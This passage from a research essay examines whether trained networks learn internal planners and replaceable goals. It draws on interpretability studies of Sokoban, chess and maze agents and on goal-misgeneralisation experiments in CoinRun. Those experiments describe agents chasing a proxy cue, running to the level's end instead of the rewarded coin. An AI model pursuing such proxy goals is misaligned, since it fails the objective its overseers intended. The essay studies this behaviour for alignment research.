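Despite his objections, Vendrov wrote that the post had moved him substantially towards expecting trained networks to search internally. Wentworth told Belrose and Pope that he doubted, though with low confidence, that internal search would be a compression in current architectures. He expects it mainly in future systems with importantly different designs. His argument therefore supports a weaker prediction about today's networks than its comparison with generalisation suggests.

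### What a general agent must know

Wentworth's argument depends on which solutions gradient descent tends to find. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that, regardless of training method or architecture, any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment. They also showed that researchers can recover this model from the agent's choices.

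The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, that its transition probabilities don't change over time, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent observes the state fully and doesn't choose actions at random. Each goal is a sequence of subgoals or a choice between several sequences, and its depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent must also be competent enough that, for every goal of depth at most n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is the maximum failure rate.

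The swing door in the earlier example opens half the time. An experimenter tells a robot to push it 100 times and offers a choice of two goals: the door opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. Each goal requires a different first action, so the robot's first action shows which one it chose. If r is 30, a competent robot will choose more than 30 openings, and if r is 70, it will choose at most 70. An optimal robot switches at r = 50, which shows that the door opens about half the time. The experimenter can repeat the test for every action and outcome to reconstruct the whole world model.

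An imperfect robot may switch at the wrong point, but Richens and colleagues proved a limit on the error. If P is the true probability of an outcome, the estimate is wrong by at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the door, P is 0.5. With a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most 0.24 for goals of depth 11, 0.07 for depth 101 and 0.02 for depth 1,001. Even with a failure rate of 90%, the robot's error is at most 0.07 at depth 1,001. An agent therefore needs accurate knowledge for long goals, even if it usually fails at them.

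The method was tested on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents violated the theorem's assumptions because they failed completely at some goals of every depth. The recovered world models were still accurate on average, and they became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that see only part of the environment and to agents that choose at random. The extension to random choice requires a failure rate below 50%. Some limit is necessary because a robot betting on the door could toss a coin between two opposite bets and win half the time, which is at least half of the best possible success rate, without knowing anything about the door.

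These results make Millidge's argument about useless knowledge look weaker for general agents. The theory of value equivalence shows that an agent with one objective can have a world model that is wrong about everything irrelevant to that objective. But an agent that must achieve many multi-step goals has to learn how its environment works, and that knowledge would also help it pursue goals it never met in training. Richens and colleagues found one exception, an agent whose goals are all due immediately after its first action. Such an agent can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities.

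Richens and colleagues make clear that the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses its knowledge to plan. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and every history would satisfy the theorem's conditions. An experimenter could work out the door's probability from the table, although the table would have no separate world model, planner or goal. No real agent could store such a table because, according to Cifuentes, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth. A real agent would have to compute many of its answers, which makes Wentworth's compression argument relevant, but the theorem leaves open how the agent would organise that computation. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which cites the theorem as proof that general agents need world models, explores both a language world model separate from the agent and one unified with it.

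The theorem also doesn't show whether agents would store goals of their own. It assumes, rather than proves, that agents can change goals without losing abilities, because it covers only agents that receive their goals as inputs from the experimenter. A network always trained on the same reward, with no goal among its inputs, doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, so the theorem gives no reason to think the network would keep a goal in a replaceable part.

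### Experiments on whether modules emerge

Biologists have studied a similar question about evolution with computer programs that make random changes to a network and keep those that help it meet a goal. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* reviews the main findings. When the goal stays constant, these simulations usually produce networks without modules, and even a network that starts modular soon loses its modules as it gains connections that improve its performance.

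The result was different when the goal kept changing but each new goal combined the same subgoals differently. In 2005 simulations of this case by Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon, the networks evolved one module for each subgoal. After each change, they kept the modules and quickly rewired the connections between them. A reusable method should help in this situation, and the simulations are the most direct support for Carlsmith's view that varied tasks matter.

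Other simulations suggest that varied goals alone aren't enough to produce modularity. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* describes gene networks whose targets alternated over time. No combination of parameters made them more modular, even when only half of a network's genes had to follow the changing targets. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* proposes that modules appear when one genotype has to produce different patterns of gene activity in different conditions, even if the evolutionary goal never changes. This is closer to training a network on many tasks at once than Kashtan and Alon's changing goals are.

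It isn't clear how much of this carries over to gradient descent, which adjusts all the weights together instead of testing random mutations. *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* distinguishes explanations in which selection favours modular networks, for example because they are more robust, from explanations in which modules are a side effect of processes such as gene duplication. Gradient descent doesn't duplicate parts of a network, so only the first kind of explanation has an obvious counterpart in training.

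These simulations also conflict with one reading of Wentworth's argument. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* explains that simulated evolution finds non-modular designs because they are far more numerous than modular ones and usually work better. Wentworth also argues from the number of solutions, but his argument favours compact procedures, which need not be separate modules. Two modules of 50 units each have 5,000 possible connections between them, counting both directions, and a network that keeps the modules apart has to hold nearly all of these close to zero. On Wentworth's way of counting, these constraints make separation less likely. His argument could therefore show that training favours general search without giving any reason for the search to keep its goal in a separate place.

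Some evidence points the other way. In comments on Wentworth's post, Bushnaq recalled that penalising connections in his group's experiments had led training to solutions that took up more space, and said the experiments also linked modularity to such solutions. He guessed that an ordinary L2 penalty might have the same effect but hadn't seen anyone test it.

In *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) tested gradient descent on tasks they made from known rules, so they knew the ideal way to divide the work among modules. They extended earlier analyses, including one by Csordás and colleagues, who learned masks over a network's weights to look for modules. In the simplest tasks, the network receives two numbers and a label for the rule, and each rule multiplies the numbers by its own pair of constants and adds the results. The ideal network has one module for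 each rule. They trained about 20,000 models on tasks with between 2 and 32 rules, comparing four designs.

| Design | How the network decides which module to use |
|---|---|
| Monolithic | It has no modules, only one large network |
| Modular | It learns to decide from the numbers and the rule label |
| Modular, label only | It learns to decide from the rule label alone |
| Perfectly specialised | The researchers assign one module to each rule |

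The perfectly specialised networks did best in most comparisons, most clearly when there were many rules. The modular networks that learned their own division of labour usually beat the monolithic ones, but often only by a small margin, and the monolithic networks sometimes did better when there were few rules. The learned division of labour left some modules hardly used while others handled several rules. This problem grew with the number of rules and persisted even when the network chose modules from the rule label alone. Mittal and colleagues conclude that modular networks can represent the perfectly specialised solution, but end-to-end training doesn't produce it.

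This result causes difficulties for both sides. Belrose and Pope's empirical premise favours training the whole network end-to-end, but these networks did better when people imposed part of the structure. The result also counts against the other side, because the networks didn't learn a separation that would have improved their performance, even when they already had the right number of modules. The experiments are limited as evidence about goals. The modules corresponded to different rules, and none of the tasks required the network to separate a goal from an ability. The researchers also gave every model unlimited new data, so the networks never had to generalise from a small sample, which is where Wentworth's argument would apply most strongly. They didn't tune the training settings for each design.

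### What an engineered planner is evidence of

MuZero's designers built in a planner, which raised the agent's scores. One could infer either that training doesn't produce planners by itself, or that training would favor them because they improve performance.

The designers' decision to add a planner is weak evidence for the first inference. Engineers may add one because it makes learning faster, even if a larger network with more training would eventually have learned to plan. The size of the planner's benefit is more informative, because an external search would add little to a network that had already learned to search as well as MCTS. MuZero's policy head never matched its search in Go, so it hadn't learned an equivalent search. But the comparison was unequal, because the policy head had one pass through the network and the search had 800 simulations. The small gaps in most other tasks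 are inconclusive, because those tasks may not need much planning.

The second inference requires more than a complete planner being useful. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, so a partly built planner has to help as well. But a world model and the part that compares its predictions are each of little use without the other. Schrittwieser and colleagues avoided this problem by training MuZero's model on its errors in predicting reward, value and policy. A network that learns only a policy from reward gets no such separate training signal. The experiments by Mittal and colleagues show that gradient descent can fail to produce a helpful structure even when most of it is already in place. Still, researchers have found signs of planning in networks that learned the puzzle game Sokoban without a built-in planner.

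Go also shows that a program can benefit from planning without benefiting from being able to change its goal. A Go program meets an enormous variety of positions, so it helps to work out new answers, but its goal is always the same.

| Training condition | Effect on learning a planner | Effect on keeping the goal replaceable |
|---|---|---|
| One goal, very varied situations (Go) | Favours it, if the network can do enough computation per move | None, since the goal never changes |
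| Many goals in one environment (the office robot) | Favours it beyond some number of goals | Favours it, for goals that arrive as inputs |
| Little computation allowed per decision | Favours stored answers | A goal input is still possible, but the network must store answers for each goal |
| Weights that the system can run repeatedly | Makes search cheaper to store | No direct effect |

The entries in the right-hand column are inferences from the arguments above, and the evidence for them is mostly indirect. They suggest that the pressure towards a goal slot is strongest for goals that change during training and weakest for those that stay the same in every task. If developers train an agent on thousands of different jobs and always reward it for satisfying the user, training favours keeping the current job replaceable. It doesn't similarly favour storing the aim of satisfying the user separately,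 so gradient descent could spread that aim across the whole network.

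## What has been found inside networks trained without a planner

Theory can suggest what training favours, but researchers have to look inside a trained network to learn what training produced. They have done this most thoroughly for agents that play the puzzle game Sokoban, and less completely for chess and mazes. A planner needs a plan, a transition model (the part of a world model that predicts how an action changes the situation) and an evaluator that chooses between plans. Researchers have found rough versions of these parts in networks whose designers built in none of them, but an objective that someone could take out and replace is much harder to find.

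### Probes and interventions

A network's activations are the numbers that its layers pass to one another as it processes an input. To test whether a Sokoban network represents the concept "a box will leave this square to the left", researchers can record its activations over thousands of moves, note what happened later in each game, and train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the concept from the activations. If the probe does well on new games, the activations contain that information. But the probe might be computing the answer from the positions of the boxes, so a careful study also trains a probe on the raw board for comparison.

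A network can also carry information that never affects its output. Researchers test for this with interventions, in which they change the activations and check whether the behaviour changes to match. Suppose two activations are 1 and 3, and the probe's weights are (2, −1) for "left" and (−1, 1) for "never". The scores are 2 − 3 = −1 for "left" and −1 + 3 = 2 for "never", so the probe predicts that no box will leave the square. Adding the "left" weights to the activations changes them to 3 and 2. The scores become 4 and −1, so the probe predicts "left". If the agent now pushes a box left from that square, the network was using the information. Other interventions set activations to zero or replace them with activations from a different input.

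### A Sokoban agent without a world model

In Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes around a small walled grid until every box is on a target. It can't pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained agents on levels with four boxes. The agents earned 10 points for completing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and lost 1 for taking a box off a target and a small amount for every step.

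DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) is a network of convolutional layers with a memory that carries over from one move to the next. Each layer applies the same small filters at every square of the grid. The main version, DRC(3,3), has three layers and runs all of them three times before each move, with each run called a "tick". It then outputs a policy and a value estimate. The network was trained by model-free reinforcement learning and has no search procedure or component for predicting the next board.

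Guez and colleagues compared it with other general-purpose networks and with three designs whose layout imitates a planning method. The table gives the share of new levels each solved.

| Network | Planning structure in the layout | After 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | None | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet (deep, convolutional, no memory) | None | 14% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | None | 25% | 92% |
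| I2A | Simulated futures | 21% | 84% |
| LSTM (memory, no convolution) | None | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | Search tree | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | Step-by-step value calculation | 12% | 56% |

DRC also behaved in ways that people associate with planning. After training on levels with four boxes, DRC(3,3) lost only 3.5% of its performance on levels with seven, whereas I2A had lost 34% in an earlier study. It also solved about 5% more medium-difficulty levels when given up to ten "thinking steps", during which the agent had to stand still at the start of a level while the network kept running. The LSTM without convolution did not improve with these steps.

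This is good evidence that DRC computes something useful over time, but it doesn't show what it computes. Guez and colleagues deliberately defined planning by behaviour. A large set of heuristics that need a few rounds to settle could produce the same improvement.

### Reading and changing the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used a stricter definition, under which an agent plans only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They trained their own DRC(3,3) and guessed two concepts it might plan with: the direction from which the agent will next step onto a given square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. The value of each concept is one of the four directions or "never".

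Each probe was very small, reading the 32 activations at a single square with one weight per activation for each answer, or 160 weights in all. The probes did far better than probes trained on the raw board. Giving a probe the eight surrounding squares as well hardly helped, so the network stores the plan for a square at that square.

Drawing the probes' outputs as arrows on the board shows the plan forming. Several chains of arrows grew at once, forward from boxes and backward from targets. In some levels, the first chain followed an attractive route that turned out to be blocked, and a longer route replaced it. In others, the agent changed which box would go to which target. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra ticks, the arrows predicted its later actions more and more accurately.

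To test whether the agent uses the plan, the researchers built levels with a short and a long route to the same end. They added the "never" vector on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size.

| Layer | Agent takes the long way round | Same, random vectors | Agent pushes a box the long way | Same, random vectors |
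|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The ability to use thinking steps also appeared during training at about the time the probes began to find clear plans. Both facts are evidence against the plan being a by-product of some other process.

These levels were simple and designed for the purpose. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a harder test on a DRC(3,3) trained for 2 billion steps. Their probe predicted over 90% of box pushes 50 steps before they happened. On difficult standard levels, editing a box's planned direction changed its movement in 49% of cases. The figure rose to 82.5% when they counted a success if any of the three alternative directions worked, because the agent often refused a push that would have trapped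 the box. When they stopped intervening, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed it. The edits therefore changed the agent's route but left intact whatever makes it prefer good routes.

The same team explained why extra time helps. At the start of a level, the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though each step reduces its reward. Its plans were worse than usual when a circle began and improved faster than usual while it lasted. Six forced thinking steps removed about 75% of the early circles. When the researchers retrained the agent with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving, it replaced many of the circles with pauses. Training on reward alone had therefore taught the agent to use more computation when its plan was poor. MuZero doesn't do this because it runs a fixed number of simulations.

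### How path channels build a plan

A probe can show that a plan exists without showing how the network makes it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the planning mechanism in the weights of the 2024 network. Each of the network's three layers has 32 channels, which are grids of activations with one number per square. Of the 96 channels, 59 hold future moves. A high number at a square in a "box right" path channel means a box on that square will move right.

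The plan develops in stages:

- The filters that read the image put positive numbers in path channels next to the boxes, the agent and the targets.
- Filters called plan extension kernels copy a positive number to the next square in the same direction. One set works forward from boxes and another works backward from targets. Weaker kernels add turns, so paths tend to run straight until something blocks them.
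- Walls produce negative numbers. The same kernels carry these back along the path, which erases its last few steps and lets another route grow.
- If two directions compete at one square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one wins.

If a box is in column 2 of an empty row and the target is in column 6, the agent has to push right from columns 2, 3, 4 and 5. In a simplified version of the process, the image filters mark columns 2 and 5, and one round of extension marks columns 3 and 4, which completes the path. If there were a wall in column 4, the two halves would meet a negative number, which would spread outwards and weaken both until a path around the wall replaced them.

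Taufeeque and colleagues confirmed this account with several interventions. Erasing the memory of all 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. To compare groups of equal size, they also erased 37 randomly chosen path channels, which still cut the share by 41.3%. To test the pruning mechanism, they made the negative numbers positive when a path was about to shrink. In the channels that hold distant moves, this stopped the neighbouring part of the path from shrinking 85% of the time, and in one large level the plan ran straight through a wall. The intervention worked only 49% of the time in channels for the next few moves, which also use negative numbers to settle competition between directions.

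Four more networks trained from different random weights developed the same kinds of channels and kernels. The mechanism for choosing between directions appeared within the first 19 million of the 2 billion training steps. So this seems to be the usual solution for DRC.

The plan extension kernels are part of a transition model, because they encode that a push to the right moves the box one square to the right. This model is much narrower than MuZero's dynamics function. It doesn't produce a predicted board, and it represents walls as negative numbers that stop a path.

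### Looking for the evaluator

The 2024 and 2025 papers differ on whether DRC compares plans by value. In 2024, the team looked for a number that scored each candidate plan and didn't find one. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network refines a plan without searching in the strict sense of generating several plans and choosing the best. A probe on the whole board predicted the network's value output almost perfectly, but they suspected it was counting the squares the agent was going to visit, since the length of the remaining route nearly determines the remaining reward.

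In 2025, the team argued that the activations in the path channels serve as the score. Targets add positive numbers to a path, obstacles add negative ones, and the network takes the stronger path. On this account, the same numbers represent both the plan and its evaluation, which would explain why the earlier search for a separate score failed.

One experiment shows how far this score is from the training reward. The training reward subtracted 0.1 points for every step, which favors short routes, and the agent usually takes them. Taufeeque and colleagues gave it a level with a route of 7 squares and another of 13, and wrote both routes into its memory with the last two squares missing from each. The network completed both routes and chose the longer one. When they left three squares missing from the longer route and two from the shorter, it chose the shorter one. The network normally chooses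 short routes because the kernels extend a path only a few squares per tick, so a short route is complete sooner. Nothing in the path channels represents the step penalty, so an engineer trying to remove the preference for short routes would find no penalty to set to zero.

Taufeeque and colleagues describe their network as a mesa-optimiser, a term from Hubinger and colleagues (2019) for a trained system that itself pursues a goal by internal reasoning. The term is reasonable for the network's planning process, which builds candidate routes, discards bad ones and acts on the best. It is less convincing as a claim about a learned objective, because the path channels score routes on a particular board, and the general rule that boxes belong on targets is in the weights that fill those channels.

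Some of those weights are easy to identify. The image filters respond to the colour of a target, and eight of the 96 channels mostly mark where targets, boxes or the agent are. An engineer could probably make the network push boxes towards another kind of object by editing the filters that respond to target-coloured squares. But this would have the same effect as recolouring the board, and it would work only for goals of the form "push boxes to marked squares". There is no obvious place to write a goal such as "keep every box away from the walls". The network gets the location of the target from its input, but its tendency to push boxes there is spread over the image filters, the extension kernels and the competition between directions.

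### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that follows AlphaZero's design, gives weaker evidence about what training does without a planner, because its policy head learned to imitate a tree search. But the network has no built-in search, and it plays strongly when choosing a move in a single pass. It learned any look-ahead it does through gradient descent, as it was trained to imitate the search.

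*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies Leela's network, a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters that keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles that have one winning move and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a smaller version of it didn't, since these were the most likely to need look-ahead.

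In one example, White gives up a knight on g6, a black pawn takes it, and a white rook moves to h4 with checkmate. If Leela looks ahead, the activations at h4 should affect its choice of the knight move. For each puzzle, the researchers prepared a slightly altered board, for example with one piece removed, that changed Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network. They then copied activations from the altered board into the original one, one square and layer at a time.

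Replacing the activations at the square of the player's second move (h4 in the example) reduced the odds of the correct first move by the equivalent of a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. Among squares other than the first move's target and the altered square, the most influential had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%. One attention head, a part of the network that moves information between squares, often carried information from the second move's square back to the first's. In over a tenth of the puzzles, setting that one connection to zero reduced the odds of the correct move by at least the equivalent of a fall from 50% to 18%. Zeroing all 4,095 other connections in the same head had a much smaller effect. A probe predicted the player's second move with 92% accuracy.

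Jenner and colleagues examined only puzzles that Leela got right, and they don't claim that it looks ahead in every position. In 83% of these puzzles, compared with 47% in the original collection, the opponent replies on the square where the first piece has just moved, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles. Jenner and colleagues also followed only the best line of play, so they had little evidence that Leela weighs one line against another.

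Cruz (2025) extended this work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, finding that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. He also reports evidence that it considers several lines of play, which is closer to search. The look-ahead behaviour varied greatly from position to position.

A later test found that look-ahead can work without determining the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) recorded the move the same network would choose if it stopped at each layer. In many puzzles, a middle layer chose the winning move but the final output did not. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved under the same selection rules. The winning line ended in checkmate in 45.6% of the forgotten puzzles.

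Sandmann and colleagues repeated the experiments of Jenner's team on the forgotten puzzles and found the same signs of look-ahead, though with smaller effects. The network forgot these puzzles because its late layers increasingly favoured safe moves. The correct move involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of them, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. When the researchers adjusted the activations to counter this preference, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

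Leela's value head rated the position after the correct move above the position after the chosen move in 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles. The network therefore had an explicit component that could have corrected the mistake, but the policy head doesn't use it. The full engine does, through its tree search. According to Sandmann and colleagues, the search that supplied the policy head's training targets would also have put almost all its weight on the right move, so the network had failed to learn from the search in these cases. Researchers who find a planning mechanism, including in Sokoban networks, still have to show that it controls the output in the cases they care about.

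### A maze agent with a movable destination

The experiment most relevant to the question of goals used a simpler task. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Ulisse Mini, Alex Turner and colleagues studied a convolutional network that had learned to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. They found eleven channels in a middle layer that tracked the cheese's position. By changing the activations in those channels, they could make the mouse head for a place with no cheese, while leaving its ability to navigate the maze largely intact.

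This is closer to replacing a goal than anything in the Sokoban work, where the edited agents still put boxes on targets. But the control was only partial. The network also used other information about the cheese, and was sometimes drawn to a part of the maze where the cheese had been during training. Researchers have also studied this kind of failure in the video game CoinRun. Mini and colleagues described the network's goal representations as redundant, distributed and retargetable.

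The edit has two possible interpretations, as KataGo's lost games did. The eleven channels could hold the mouse's destination, or they could hold its information about where the cheese is, in which case the edit gives it a false belief and leaves its goal unchanged. This agent has no scoring rule that could help show which is right.

### The three tests

Designers set aside at most a value output for the objective in these networks, so the table of results for the location, steering and replacement tests also lists the closest thing to an explicit objective that training produced.

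| Network | Objective in a designated component? | Steers choices at decision time? | Replaceable while abilities survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC (Sokoban) | Only a value output for use in training | No; the plan in the path channels does | Not tested; edits to the plan change the route and leave the goal alone |
| Leela's network without search | Yes, a value head | No; the policy head chooses alone | Not tested |
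| Maze network | None that chooses the moves | No; learned channels that track the cheese do, in part | In part; edits move the destination but can't set a new kind of goal |

Like Dreamer's critic, DRC's value output matters only during training. The components that steer the agent represent a plan or a location, both of which depend on the current board. Nobody has reported a component in these networks that stores the objective. Such a component would have to stay the same across boards and be editable.

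The evidence supports neither side of the goal-slot debate completely. Belrose and Pope doubt that networks run long chains of internal reasoning, and DRC's iterative planning is a clear counterexample, at least in a recurrent network. Their picture of goals fits better, since DRC's preference for short routes looks like a value from outside but is a side effect of how its parts work together. Wentworth's expectation of general-purpose search fits less well, because DRC's procedure handles any arrangement of boxes and targets but accepts only one type of goal.

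### How much the architecture helped

DRC has no built-in planner, but its layout suits Sokoban. A push affects neighbouring squares and works the same way everywhere on the board, and a convolutional filter has the same two properties. The network therefore needs to learn how to extend a path only once, and can then apply the rule at every square and on every tick. Wentworth's compression argument depends on this kind of reuse to make a planner compact.

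The comparisons by Guez and colleagues partly separate the effects of convolution, memory and repeated layers. The LSTM, which had memory but no convolution, solved only 74% of levels and gained nothing from extra time, while the ResNet, which had convolution but no memory, solved 96%. Running one layer nine times per move was less effective than running three layers three times. Nine layers run once learned more slowly at first but eventually did better on medium-difficulty levels, solving 94% against 91.5%. Convolution therefore seems to matter most for this game, and repeating the layers within a move seems to help early learning more than the final result.

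A network can form a plan without recurrence. Taufeeque's team trained a ResNet in 2024 and found that a probe could read its plan about as accurately as DRC's. The ResNet computes the whole plan afresh on each move, so it can't improve the plan by waiting. It had more than twice as many parameters as DRC but solved 59.4% of medium-difficulty levels after 2 billion steps, compared with DRC's 76.6%.

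The layout also lets the network plan on boards larger than those used in training. The 2024 team replaced DRC's final layers, which accept only a 10 × 10 board, with a small readout that works at any size. The network then solved some levels with three to four times the area of its training levels. On long zigzag levels it failed above 15 × 15, because the values in the path channels shrank as the path got longer. In 2025, the team multiplied the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2, and the network solved zigzags up to 25 × 25.

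Leela has neither convolution nor recurrence, and it runs each of its layers once per move. But its designers gave every square its own activations, so Jenner and colleagues knew where to look for future moves. A built-in planner is still stronger on the hardest problems. On Guez's hardest Sokoban levels, a tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94% in 10 hours, while the nine-layer DRC solved 80% in under 48 minutes.

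### From small games to larger networks

DRC has about 1.3 million parameters, and even the researchers who know it best can't explain all its behaviour. They couldn't label 21 of its 96 channels, and they don't know how the agent decides to leave one box and work on another. Leela is about 85 times larger, and the published work on it describes how information about a few future moves travels between squares, but not the whole algorithm. Current language models are far larger still, and research on planning inside them has to work with much less complete descriptions.

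Probes also depend on researchers guessing correctly which concepts to look for. Bush and colleagues could name two in advance because Sokoban has a grid, a handful of objects and an obvious notion of a plan. Nobody has an equivalent list for an agent that writes software or negotiates contracts, so a failed probe would be weak evidence that a concept is absent. Similarly, the 2024 team failed to find a value for each plan, but in 2025 they raised the possibility that it had a different form.

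Scale might change the result in either direction, because a larger network has room both for a more general planner and for more stored answers. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a ResNet and in a simplified Pac-Man game, but they say it is still an open question whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in a general environment.

The more serious limitation for the goal-slot question is that the training objective never changed. Storing the objective separately would not have helped DRC, so both sides of the debate would predict its lack of a goal slot. A more informative experiment would train the same architecture on many objectives, such as pushing boxes to targets in some levels and clearing a corridor in others, with an input indicating the current one. Researchers could then use the same probes and interventions to test whether one set of path channels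 served all the objectives and whether the network kept the current objective in one place.

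## Behaviour when the rewarded cue and the intended goal come apart

Researchers can learn something about an agent's goal by changing its surroundings while keeping its reward function fixed. Two things may always occur together in training, such as a coin and the end of a level, even though only one of them is rewarded. Separating them at test time shows which one the agent follows.

### The moved coin

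Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran this test on CoinRun, a platform game that generates new levels automatically. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Its only reward is 10 points for touching the coin, which ends the level. In every training level, the coin lay next to the wall at the right end. They used PPO to train a network on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps. The network had a policy output (the actor) and a value output (the critic), but no world model or planner.

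For the test, Langosco and colleagues put the coin at random places that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged enemies and crossed the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than the training reward. They distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

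An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes. To estimate how often, *CoinRun* (2023), a replication, used a baseline agent, which collected the moved coin in 55.50% of levels. The trained agent collected it in 59.13%. The researchers thought this small lead could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, and they saw it run straight past coins.

When Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agents became far more likely to go for it, and randomising more levels helped further. Rohin Shah and colleagues found in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere.

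It is surprising that placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels was enough. If an agent that always runs right collects about 55% of randomly placed coins, ignoring the coin in those levels lowers its average reward by only 0.02 × 0.45 × 10, or about 0.09 points out of a possible 10. Many policies could have handled those levels in some other way and still failed elsewhere, so the result supports Belrose and Pope's argument that counting the ways to fit the training data predicts generalisation poorly.

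Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, and it learned to go to that corner. When they instead let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner during training, the agent still relied on location unless the region was quite large.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes a remedy based on regret, the difference between an agent's score on a level and the best possible score. An agent that runs past the coin loses 0.09 points on average but all 10 on the worst level. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training approximately maximises the average score, but not when it approximately minimises the worst regret. In grid-world experiments, methods that choose training levels by regret were more robust to goal misgeneralisation than methods that randomise the levels,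 though they didn't always find the policy that minimises the worst regret.

### Different objectives in the actor and the critic

The critic is a designated component, so Langosco and colleagues could test it directly. They compared its value estimates on 950 images from different parts of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

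The experimenters then made the end wall permeable. The critic's value estimate was highest just before the wall, so an actor pursuing what the critic valued would stop there or come back. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept moving right. The reward was for touching the coin, the critic valued being at the wall, and the actor went as far right as it could.

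Correcting the critic would not have corrected this agent, because only the actor selects actions once training is over. Langosco and colleagues point out that the actor could pursue the wrong goal even if the critic had learned the true value function.

The network may not have had the information it needed to pursue the coin. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) studied PPO agents in CoinRun that could ask a supervisor for help. Methods that used the agent's internal state to decide when to ask for help asked only after the agent had made mistakes. Further investigation suggested that the internal state did not represent the coin at all. If so, editing a goal inside the agent could not redirect it to the coin.

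### Would a reward predictor have done better?

An agent with an explicit reward predictor would have learned from the same levels, where the coin and the end wall always appeared together. At least two rules fit those levels perfectly, one that rewards reaching the coin and one that rewards reaching the wall.

| Event | True reward | Prediction if it learned "coin" | Prediction if it learned "end wall" |
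|---|---|---|---|
| Training: touches the coin at the end wall | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Training: any other step | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test: touches a coin in mid-level | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Test: reaches the end wall, no coin there | 0 | 0 | 10 |

A rule based on the coin and one based on the wall both have zero error in training, so the loss does not favor the coin. Which one the network learns depends on which cue is easier to learn. A reward predictor might be slightly more likely than a policy to learn the coin, since it has to predict exactly when the reward comes, while a policy only has to keep moving right. But the distance to the wall predicts that moment almost as well as the coin does. The critic, which was also trained to predict reward on these levels, came to rely on the wall.

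Explicit reward models can pick up the wrong cues in practice. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied models that learn a reward from people's preferences between pairs of behaviours. The models' errors were worse when irrelevant features correlated with the preferences, when the preferences were noisy, and when observations were incomplete. Policies trained on the mistaken rewards moved into unfamiliar situations, where the predicted reward was high and the true reward was low. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this problem "reward confusion" and compares it to CoinRun.

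A reward predictor would have an advantage in another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments. Their agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting keys was a good strategy. At test the ratio was reversed, and the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests. The training data separate the cue from the goal, because picking up a key earns nothing and opening a chest earns a reward, so a reward predictor could learn the correct rule. The value function would still overrate keys because they were scarce in training, so a planner with a short search might hoard them too.

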